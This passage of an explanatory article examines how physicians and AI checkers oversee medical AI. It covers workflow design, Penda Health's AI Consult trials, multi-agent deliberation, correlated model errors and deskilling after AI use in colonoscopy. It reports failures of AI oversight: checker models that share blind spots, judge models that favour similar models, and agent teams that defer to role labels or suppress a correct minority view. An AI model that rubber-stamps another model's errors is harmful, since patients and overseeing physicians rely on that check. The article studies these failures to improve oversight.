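This sounds like the opposite of the advice to get the AI's list first, but the two are compatible. One protects the physician from the AI and the other protects the AI from the physician. A clinic could do both:

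1. The physician records a diagnosis where the AI can't read it.
2. The AI analyses the case without that diagnosis.
3. The software shows the two answers side by side.
4. The physician decides.

The two trials above didn't test this sequence with physicians. In the AI-second group, the system received both texts, with only an instruction to ignore one of them. Even withholding that text wouldn't fully separate the AI from other people's opinions in a clinic, because a patient's record is full of them, such as the referring physician's guess of pneumonia.

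### Making the physician answer first

Requiring an answer before showing the advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which covers designs that make people think before they can rely on a machine. Everett and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, whose title reports that such designs "can reduce overreliance on AI".

Physicians who commit to an answer first can still defer to the AI when it is wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and they gave up about a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much answering first helped.

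AI-second physicians took 57 seconds longer per case than AI-first physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six of the 43 did not always follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the vignette without their own answers. Without those six, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. For 20 patients a day, an extra 57 to 92 seconds each adds 19 to 31 minutes, which could use up all the spare time of the physician in the earlier example.

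Physicians can also enter a diagnosis without thinking. If the software hides its advice until they fill in the diagnosis box, a physician with a full waiting room may type the first thing that comes to mind. If the software then passes that answer to an easily influenced model, it can make the advice worse. It makes more sense to require an answer only where a mistake would do serious harm, such as when diagnosing new chest pain, and not for every repeat prescription.

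### An AI that interrupts only when it finds a problem

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tried to avoid this drawback by letting clinicians work normally. Its tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background whenever a clinician moves on from an important field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to read and acknowledge a warning before continuing. Most users are clinical officers rather than physicians. Clinical officers have three years of training and a one-year internship.

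Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. An early version showed nothing when all was well, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. Penda added the green tick so that they would not have to wait.

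*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports on 39,849 visits in 2025, when about half of the clinicians had access to the tool. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

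At first, clinicians largely ignored the warnings. The share of visits that ended with a warning still red was 35–40% in both groups, even though only the AI group saw the warnings. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached clinicians and showed each one how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other. The AI group also triggered fewer warnings as the study went on, which suggests that its clinicians learned from the warnings.

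This design protects a clinician's first judgement from the AI but leaves the AI exposed to the clinician. It sees only what the clinician has written, and the model behind it was the easiest to steer of all those that Lopez and colleagues tested. Nobody has measured steering in AI Consult itself. But the reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those where its last verdict on treatment was green. The corresponding rates for red were 46.2% and 68.1%, so the colours carried real information. A green tick still doesn't mean that the diagnosis is right. (The rates are themselves rough, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.)

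The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, preventing each error took about an hour of additional clinician time, and that hour also prevented at least one treatment error. The extra time seems worthwhile if the errors were serious, but patients' own reports of how they felt eight days later did not differ significantly between the two groups.

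### The randomised trial that followed

A later trial tested whether patients do better when clinicians use AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed results for 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis.

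Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was an optimistic effect to expect. The tool could usefully reduce treatment failure or have no effect.

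Kenyan family physicians who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. epocrates quotes Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, as saying that the tool "clearly improves aspects of clinical decision-making" but that turning this into measurable benefit for patients is much harder. Detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients.

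The reviewers also looked at 1,000 red warnings and at what the clinicians did about them:

| | Of 1,000 red warnings |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 |
| Clinician followed it fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| Reviewers thought the clinician's response justified | 284 |

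The advice was usually good, and the clinicians' usual mistake was to follow only some of it or none, so automation bias was not the main problem here. Unlike the earlier study, which used coaching and rankings, this one gave clinicians no incentives to use the tool. That may also be why the tool added so little time, with a median visit of 11 minutes in both groups, since clicking away a warning takes almost no time.

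Rankings are a risky solution, however, because a clinician who knows that managers count every warning left in red has a reason to clear the 42 bad ones too. Penda could reduce that risk by having someone review a sample of the ignored warnings and crediting clinicians for the ones they were right to ignore.

### The AI prepares the case and a physician approves it later

In the last workflow, the AI does most of the consultation. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system called g-AMIE. It interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice, and a second component checks every message for such advice. g-AMIE then writes a structured note with a diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and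 either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

In 60 simulated cases with actors as patients, the review took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. It also doesn't have to happen while the patient is waiting. Most physicians would be faster in person than by text, though.

The reviewing physicians approved the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Their edits made the diagnosis better in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. g-AMIE's drafts left less to improve than the human clinicians' did, so these results are weaker evidence against human review than they seem. g-AMIE's top diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for early-career physicians and 63.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same rules. Reviewers improved the diagnosis in 20% of the early-career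 physicians' cases and about 17% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases. Some edits also shortened the note by deleting the reasons for the diagnosis, which may have lowered its score.

The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had done the interview, so if they accepted too much, trust in machines in particular was not the reason. This fits Zwaan and colleagues' objection to the Qazi trial.

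A reviewer can use the transcript to correct a wrong conclusion, but cannot easily make up for a question that was never asked. The researchers listed ten warning signs to ask about in each case, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, more than either group of clinicians. But if g-AMIE never asked the breathless patient about a swollen leg, the transcript would contain no sign of a clot, and the physician would have to notice the gap and contact the patient. By the test at the start, this physician has time and authority but very little independent evidence.

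A physician who still sees the patient is in a better position. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients chatted with a related system, AMIE, up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. The physician received the transcript and a summary with possible diagnoses, then saw the patient as usual. AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the physicians found the material useful for preparing.

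The physicians could examine the patient and ask whatever AMIE had missed, but they had also read its list before forming a view. The patients had read it too, and may have described their symptoms differently as a result. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the list anchored anyone. The arrangement also didn't save physicians' time overall, because another physician watched every chat live in case something went wrong. These observers never had to stop a chat, which is encouraging, but 100 chats are too few to rule out a danger that arises once in several hundred.

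## When one AI checks another

In the AMIE study in Boston, a physician watched every chat live, which few clinics could afford for long. A second AI would be much cheaper. It could check all 100 of the daily AI outputs in the earlier primary care example, including the 85 that the physician has no time to check properly. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) calls continuous case-by-case human oversight "neither scalable nor cognitively sustainable" and recommends independent AI agents as auditors.

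A second AI can also make matters worse. It may share the first one's blind spots and approve the errors it was meant to catch. If the two systems exchange messages about the case, a mistake in the first one's answer can spread to the second. When they agree, the physician may feel reassured and stop looking, which makes a shared blind spot dangerous, whereas on its own it would only make the checker useless.

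### How good the checker has to be

Suppose an AI errs in 10% of cases and the physician catches half of the errors, so 5% of cases reach patients with an error. The effect of adding a checker depends on what it misses and on how the physician reacts:

| | Errors left after the checker | Share the physician catches | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Checker misses 70%, physician as careful as before | 7% | 50% | 3.5% |
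| Checker misses 70%, physician reassured | 7% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Independent checker misses 10%, physician reassured | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |

In the third row, more errors reach patients than with no checker at all, even though the checker removed three errors in ten.

Let $m$ be the share of errors that the checker misses, $d_1$ the physician's detection rate without the checker, and $d_2$ the detection rate with it. The checker does harm when $m \times (1 - d_2)$ is greater than $1 - d_1$, or

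$$m > \frac{1 - d_1}{1 - d_2}$$

In this example, the threshold is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The first AI's error rate cancels out, so the threshold is the same for an AI that errs in 1% of cases.

If the physician stops checking altogether, $d_2$ is zero and the threshold equals the physician's own miss rate. The checker has then replaced the physician and needs to catch more errors than the physician did, which may not be hard. The junior clinicians in the hallucination study caught only 15.8% of false statements, so a checker that missed 80% would have been an improvement even if they had stopped looking.

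The rule assumes that all errors are equally harmful, that someone corrects every error the checker catches, and that the checker never turns a right answer into a wrong one. It also does not account for the time spent on false alarms.

A physician's detection rate can fall even if the physician is as careful as ever. Suppose five of ten errors are obvious, and the physician would catch only those. If a checker first catches three of the obvious ones, seven errors remain, and the physician catches two. The detection rate drops from 50% to 29%, and five errors still reach patients. A hospital should look for a checker that catches what its physicians miss, which may not be the one that catches the most errors.

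The drop from 50% to 20% is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. Studies of medical AI teams have mostly compared the AI's answers and left out the physicians who would read them. The closest evidence is from Chanda and colleagues' study, where physicians gave up correct answers far more often when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer. A second AI's approval could have a weaker or stronger effect than a citation.

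In a fairly small experiment, researchers could show physicians the same flawed outputs with and without a note that a second AI agreed. About 40 readings of flawed outputs in each group would usually be enough to detect a drop from 50% to 20% in how often physicians catch the flaws, but detecting a drop to 40% would take nearly 400 per group.

### Models that fail together

How many errors an AI checker misses depends largely on how often it errs on the same cases as the system it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured these correlated errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349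 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

The 60% is how often the two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not the checker's miss rate. If a checker answers each question without seeing the first model's answer and objects whenever the two differ, it misses an error only when it makes the same one. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the first model got wrong, it misses 0.5 × 60% = 30% of the errors, much less than the 70% in the example. A checker that reads the first model's answer before forming its own may do worse, because it can be steered by that answer, as an AI is by clinicians' input.

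Buying the two models from different companies helps only a little. On the 71-model leaderboard, coming from the same company raised the rate of shared wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

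Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. A hospital that checks a strong AI with a weaker one should therefore expect many false alarms.

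Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. They measured similarity as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Correcting for accuracy matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy.

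Nine models then graded written answers from other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

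Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent opinions. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $\phi$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\,\phi}$$

independent votes. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one contradicted the other. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 votes. By the same formula, a typical pair of these models is worth 1.4 votes. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and is worth 1.25. (At the average correlation, the three models planned for the traffic light in the warning-cue trial would be worth about 1.7.)

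Obvious remedies didn't help. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the panel to 1.9 votes, because the best models failed on the same hard items. Asking the models to reason step by step also reduced it to 1.9. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel on one set of sentences and better on the others.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%, so agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked. Disagreement was a useful warning, because the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time when at least one model disagreed. These disputed items made up 68% of all items and contained about 90% of the panel's errors.

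These were language tasks rather than medical cases, and "wrong" meant differing from the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed with one another. Correlation was somewhat lower on the items that people found clear, but the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. The studies by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues also used general questions and models that are now old. Hospitals would need to measure the correlation on their own cases.

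### When AI specialists confer

Some developers go beyond a single check and build multi-agent systems, in which several models, or several copies of one, discuss or review a case before answering. The agents may play a cardiologist, a surgeon and a chair, as in a hospital case conference. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined how six such designs reach their answers. They tested each design with four models on 100 questions from each of six medical datasets, for a total of 14,400 cases. All the agents in a team used the same model.

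The teams' accuracy was uneven. Some beat a single copy of their model, but many scored lower when the single copy was already strong.

To find out what went wrong, Zhu and colleagues listed ten kinds of failure from a sample of 3,600 discussion logs. Two clinicians then reviewed 360 further logs and found no new kinds. The framework, MedAgentAudit, has an AI auditor check for the ten failures at set points in each discussion, without interfering in it.

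| Stage | Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent states a fact or visual finding that the case doesn't support | 16.63% |
| | An agent ignores the image or other required input | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Agents repeat their initial views without re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| | An agent gives no specialist reasoning for its role | 42.73% |
| | The assigned roles don't fit the question | 22.71% |
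| | Agents leave a conflict unresolved | 9.33% |
| Final answer | The system follows an agent's role, not the evidence (authority bias) | 28.76% |
| | The answer contradicts an earlier round | 18.53% |
| | The summary overlooks incompatible reasons for the same answer | 5.48% |
| | The majority suppresses a correct minority view | 5.11% |

Some failures can only occur in certain designs, so those rates cover fewer cases.

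The 98.42% figure is less serious than it sounds, because a single repetition in a long discussion is enough to count, and repeating a right answer does no harm. Still, the auditor found repetition in about 87% of individual checks, so the agents rarely took the fresh look at the evidence that a second opinion is meant to provide.

Unsupported observations are rarer but can do more damage. In one pathology question, an agent chose the right answer but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and the image for a scene from an operation. The other agents built on this description, and the team unanimously chose a wrong answer. A physician shown only the result would have seen full agreement, with no sign that it came from a misread label.

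Even if one agent gets it right, the team may overrule it. In a brain-scan case, an agent playing a radiologist noticed enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain), but the final answer followed two other agents that called them normal. Deferring to the specialist isn't reliable either. In a pelvic CT case, two agents kept the same answer in the second round, but the system switched to a different answer because it came from the agent labelled "Radiology". These labels are only instructions to a general model, so the radiologist agent has no more training than the surgeon agent.

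Authority bias rose from 35.30% of checks at the first synthesis to 63.23% at the second and 68.75% at the third. Suppression of a correct minority also rose, from under 4% in the first round to 17–19% later. Several of the designs stop when the agents agree, so later rounds contain mostly disputed cases, where both failures are more likely. Deference building up over time may also explain some of the increase.

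The auditor is an AI, Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the audited models. To test it, three clinicians independently judged each of 400 samples, half of which the auditor had flagged. The auditor detected 96.5% of the failures and cleared 80.8% of the samples without one, as judged by the clinicians' majority vote. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures found with the share of flags that are right, was 0.845. The clinicians rejected 48 of its 200 flags, so the rates in the table are probably somewhat too high. For example, if a quarter of the flags for unsupported observations are wrong, the true rate would be closer to 13%, plus the few cases the auditor missed.

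A team built from a single model can still improve an answer. Bokov and colleagues tested eight models on 190 difficult published cases, with each model playing every role in its own team. The AI specialists wrote separate opinions and then reviewed a joint report for up to five rounds. The final report scored higher than the lead specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. However, one of the eight models graded the reports. The final report also took many more model calls to produce, so the improvement may have come from the extra computing rather than the discussion. Bokov and colleagues also cite a large benchmark in which AI teams were only moderately more accurate than single models but used over ten times as much text.

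### Where a second model helped

The strongest evidence for AI checking comes from NOHARM, a benchmark based on real questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists at Stanford. Wu and colleagues altered minor details to protect the patients. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). An AI loses points for recommending a harmful action and for leaving out a needed one, an error most exams don't measure.

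The first version tested 31 models on 100 cases. A second model, and sometimes a third, received instructions to revise the first model's advice to avoid harm. Review by different models raised the safety score by 8.0 percentage points compared with single models. More varied three-model teams gave safer advice. The advice was also more complete and contained fewer inappropriate recommendations, so the teams didn't become safer just by recommending everything. The highest-scoring team combined an open-source model, a proprietary model and a tool that searches medical references.

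A revised version in 2026 added 1,000 variants of the cases and newer models, and its conclusion is more guarded. Combining three leading models did not always help, and the gains depended on using a strong model as the final reviewer. Teams that mixed models from different companies still did better than models from one company reviewing their own work. Wu and colleagues warn that combining models without regard to their order or strength can make the advice worse.

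These results seem to conflict with the correlation studies, but the tasks differ. In Kohli's experiment, each model chose one of a few labels, so a vote could only keep or discard an answer. A treatment plan is a list, and a second model can add to it. If the first recommends an antibiotic and the second adds a kidney test that nobody has ordered, the plan improves even if the two models share most of their errors. Such additions matter because omissions caused more than 80% of the potentially severe errors in NOHARM.

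Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, also found large gains from mixing companies. They tested three "councils" of four models each on 100 written eye cases:

1. Each model answers separately.
2. Each model ranks all four answers without knowing which model wrote them.
3. A chair, which is one of the four, reads the answers and reviews and writes the final answer.

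| Type of model | Potentially harmful answers: average member | Potentially harmful answers: council | Correct diagnosis: average member | Correct diagnosis: council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading proprietary | 22.5% | 10.0% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Fast proprietary | 31.8% | 16.0% | 86.5% | 96.0% |
| Open-source | 38.5% | 22.0% | 83.2% | 91.0% |

The comparison with an average member favors the councils, because a hospital could simply buy the best member. GPT-5.2 alone gave potentially harmful answers less often than the fast council it belonged to, by 7 percentage points. An AI graded the answers, and a second AI judge agreed with it only moderately about which were harmful, though it too found less harm from the councils.

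Omissions made up 60% of the councils' harmful answers, compared with 45% for single models. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that a search for consensus may discard findings that only one model raised. But the councils gave far fewer harmful answers overall, so harm purely from omission also fell, from about 14% of all answers to 10%. Harm that involved a wrong recommendation fell further, from 17% to 6%. The councils were better at removing bad advice than at adding missing advice, which physicians may also find harder to spot.

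### Physicians on the same cases

The first version of NOHARM also tested ten physicians, who scored below the best model on safety and below the average model on completeness but were no worse at avoiding inappropriate recommendations. The revised version includes a randomised study of 101 US generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked.

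Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but the plans still scored below many of the AI systems alone. Some physicians hardly used the AI, and those who did use it averaged fewer than two exchanges per case. They also left out many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. Adding all of its suggestions to their plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans they submitted or GPT-5.4's advice alone. The physicians and GPT-5.4 therefore each contributed useful things that the other had left out.

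The size of the physicians' deficit is uncertain because the automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. A busy physician may not write down that the patient should come back if the symptoms get worse, even if they would say so in the room. Wu and colleagues also note that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which physicians and models may not see as part of answering the question. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems, so a checker that makes physicians ignore good advice could also hurt patients.

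### What makes a second check useful

A useful checker should differ from the first AI in the information it uses. In the apixaban example, two models from different companies could both rely on the outdated weight in the record, so their agreement on a dose would not show that it was right. A simple program that requires a weight from the past six months would do better than a third LLM. Similarly, a checker that can see the original scan is more useful than one that reads only the first AI's description of it.

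The checker should also reach its own judgement before it sees the first one. Suppose the first AI diagnoses pneumonia in the patient with a clot in the lung. If the checker is asked whether pneumonia is right, it may look for fever and a cough, find both and approve, whereas if it is asked for its own diagnosis, it may notice the swollen leg. The evidence for this is less direct than for mixing models, because some of the successful teams in NOHARM worked by revising an earlier answer. But a separate first judgement stops an early misreading from spreading, as it did in the pathology case, and leaves a record of whether the two systems really agreed.

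That record is useful only if the physician sees the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing how the agents voted, the reasons for any dissenting votes and any unresolved contradictions. A physician with 30 spare minutes a day can't read a five-agent debate for every patient, so most of this has to fit on one line, such as "Second system suggests a clot: swollen leg, clear X-ray". The display can link to the full discussion.

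Suppose the independent checker from the first example reviews 100 outputs, ten of which are wrong. It flags nine of the errors and nine of the 90 correct outputs. The physician needs 36 minutes to review the 18 flagged outputs at two minutes each, compared with 200 minutes to review all 100. Only one of the 82 unflagged outputs is wrong. If the checker instead misses 70% of errors and raises the same number of false alarms, seven of the 88 unflagged outputs are wrong, or 8%, which is hardly better than the 10% with no checker. The software could label the unflagged outputs "verified" in both cases, and the physician would have no way to tell which checker was in use.

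## Skill, training and monitoring after the AI is in use

A physician who leaves most of the checking to software also gets less practice at it. A physician needs an independent opinion to disagree with an AI, and forming one is a skill that fades without use. AHRQ calls this deskilling and gives the example of a radiologist who gradually loses confidence or proficiency in reading scans without algorithmic help.

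Trainees who always read scans with AI may never learn to read without it, whereas a radiologist who qualified in 2010 read thousands of scans alone before the first AI tool arrived. The hospital would also have no record of a trainee's earlier performance without AI to compare with.

### Colonoscopy on days without AI

The main evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

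Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the endoscopists worked both with and without it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

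| | Colonoscopies | ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Advanced adenomas were about equally common in both periods, so the missing growths were probably mostly lower-risk, but there were too few advanced adenomas to draw a firm conclusion.

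The study is observational, and the mix of patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The decline remained after adjusting for age and sex. But the new patients may have differed in other ways, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients.

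If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both later detection rates, with and without the AI, would be lower, and the three-point gap between them would be the AI's ordinary benefit. Deskilling would produce the same pattern, so the rate with the AI on can't distinguish the two explanations. The endoscopists may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

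Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Regression to the mean can explain why rates fell more at the best centres than at the others, but it explains the overall fall only if the combined rate for all four centres was unusually high that autumn.

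Budzyń and colleagues point out that many trials compare AI-assisted colonoscopy with unaided colonoscopy by endoscopists who use AI on other days. If the decline is real and using AI has made these endoscopists worse at unaided colonoscopy, the trials overestimate AI's benefit.

### Later studies found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They measured how often the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

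| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI than before it. But the confidence interval for the experienced group allows a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. These endoscopists also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have largely ignored it, in which case they had little chance to become dependent on it.

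Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. They tested endoscopists who had stopped using the AI, while the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. The effect may therefore be temporary. That seems plausible, because someone with 27 years' experience is unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma, but could easily get used to waiting for the software to mark it. If so, the problem is attention more than skill, and patients are most at risk on the day the software breaks down.

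The inexperienced group's results are weak evidence about people who learn with AI from the start, because each of them had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies. They also gained well over a year of experience during the study, which could have hidden some deskilling. Their detection rate, adjusted for differences between the endoscopists, was about the same after the period of AI use as before it. The AI therefore helped them while it was on, but they seem to have learned little from it.

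The Kenyan clinicians who used AI Consult seemed to learn, since they triggered fewer warnings over time. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* found this decline even in warnings about history-taking, so it wasn't just a result of earlier warnings improving later steps in the same visit. One possible reason is that AI Consult comments on what a clinician has already written, while a colonoscopy tool points to a growth before the endoscopist has a chance to find it.

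A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved even without AI, while those with low rates stayed the same. The study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The patients examined with AI may also have been at lower risk in ways the matching did not account for. But if the software does distract endoscopists from dangerous growths, a hospital that monitored only the overall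 detection rate would not detect the problem.

### Training people to find errors

Courses in AI literacy mostly teach physicians how to judge a product. *From Algorithm to Bedside* advises clinicians to ask about a tool's intended use, its performance in different patient groups and the consequences of its mistakes, and to learn the reporting standards for AI studies. This advice is more useful for choosing software than for judging a particular recommendation. In the Qazi trial, physicians who had received 20 hours of training still followed planted errors.

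*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes more practical exercises, in which clinicians would assess the patient before seeing the AI's advice, look systematically for contradictions, pause when the advice conflicts with what they see at the bedside, and practise in simulations where the AI is set up to be wrong. These ideas are sensible, but the paper does not test them.

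The main risk is that such training makes physicians suspicious of everything. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found studies in which trust collapsed after people saw an AI make mistakes, even though its performance was within expected bounds. To tell suspicion from skill, a trial has to measure how often physicians reject right advice as well as wrong advice. Psychologists combine the two rates as

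$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong advice rejected}) - z(\text{share of right advice rejected})$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that a person is better at telling right advice from wrong. In this invented example, two courses raise the rejection of wrong advice equally:

| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
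| After course A | 60% | 22% | 1.03 |
| After course B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |

Course A only made physicians more suspicious of the AI. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, they now catch two more errors but also reject about 11 more correct recommendations. The two courses would score the same in a trial that counted only the planted errors physicians caught. We can't tell which kind of course the physicians in the trials of AI-trained physicians took, because those trials had no untrained group.

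There is better evidence that ordinary clinical experience protects against wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a much larger difference between junior and senior radiology residents, but it tested only 20 people. If knowing the subject protects physicians more than knowing about AI, a hospital might do better to use its training hours for reading scans without AI.

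### What a 2% override rate means

A hospital that wants to know whether its physicians are deciding will probably start with the override rate, because the software often records it already. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists it among the indicators to monitor after deployment. By itself, though, the rate says very little. In each of these invented clinics, physicians override 20 of 1,000 recommendations:

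| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Overrides | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 18 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 2 | 90 |

Clinic A has an excellent AI and attentive physicians, while clinic B has a mediocre AI and physicians who miss nine in ten of its errors. Setting a 5% target for how often physicians reject the AI's advice would not help, because clinic A's physicians could reach it only by rejecting good advice.

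Reviewing a sample of the recommendations that physicians accepted makes the clinics easy to tell apart. In a sample of 100, a reviewer would expect to find about nine errors in clinic B and probably none in clinic A. At two minutes per case, reviewing 100 cases takes a little over three hours. The reviewer should judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, or they may make the same mistakes as the physicians.

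Review time is also easy to measure, though it is more reliable for detecting a missing review than for confirming a real one. A 300-word note takes more than a minute to read at normal speed, so a physician who signs it after five seconds has not read it all. But a physician who keeps a note open for four minutes may have been on the phone. Checking whether physicians slow down when a case is difficult or the recommendation is unusual is more informative. If they spend the same eight seconds on every case, they are probably not making the decisions themselves.

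A more direct measure is how often physicians agreed with the AI when later evidence, such as a biopsy or a return visit, showed it was wrong. This measure takes time and is likely to make physicians look better than they are, because the errors they catch are recorded at once, while a cancer that both they and the AI missed may not be found for years.

### Planting errors on purpose

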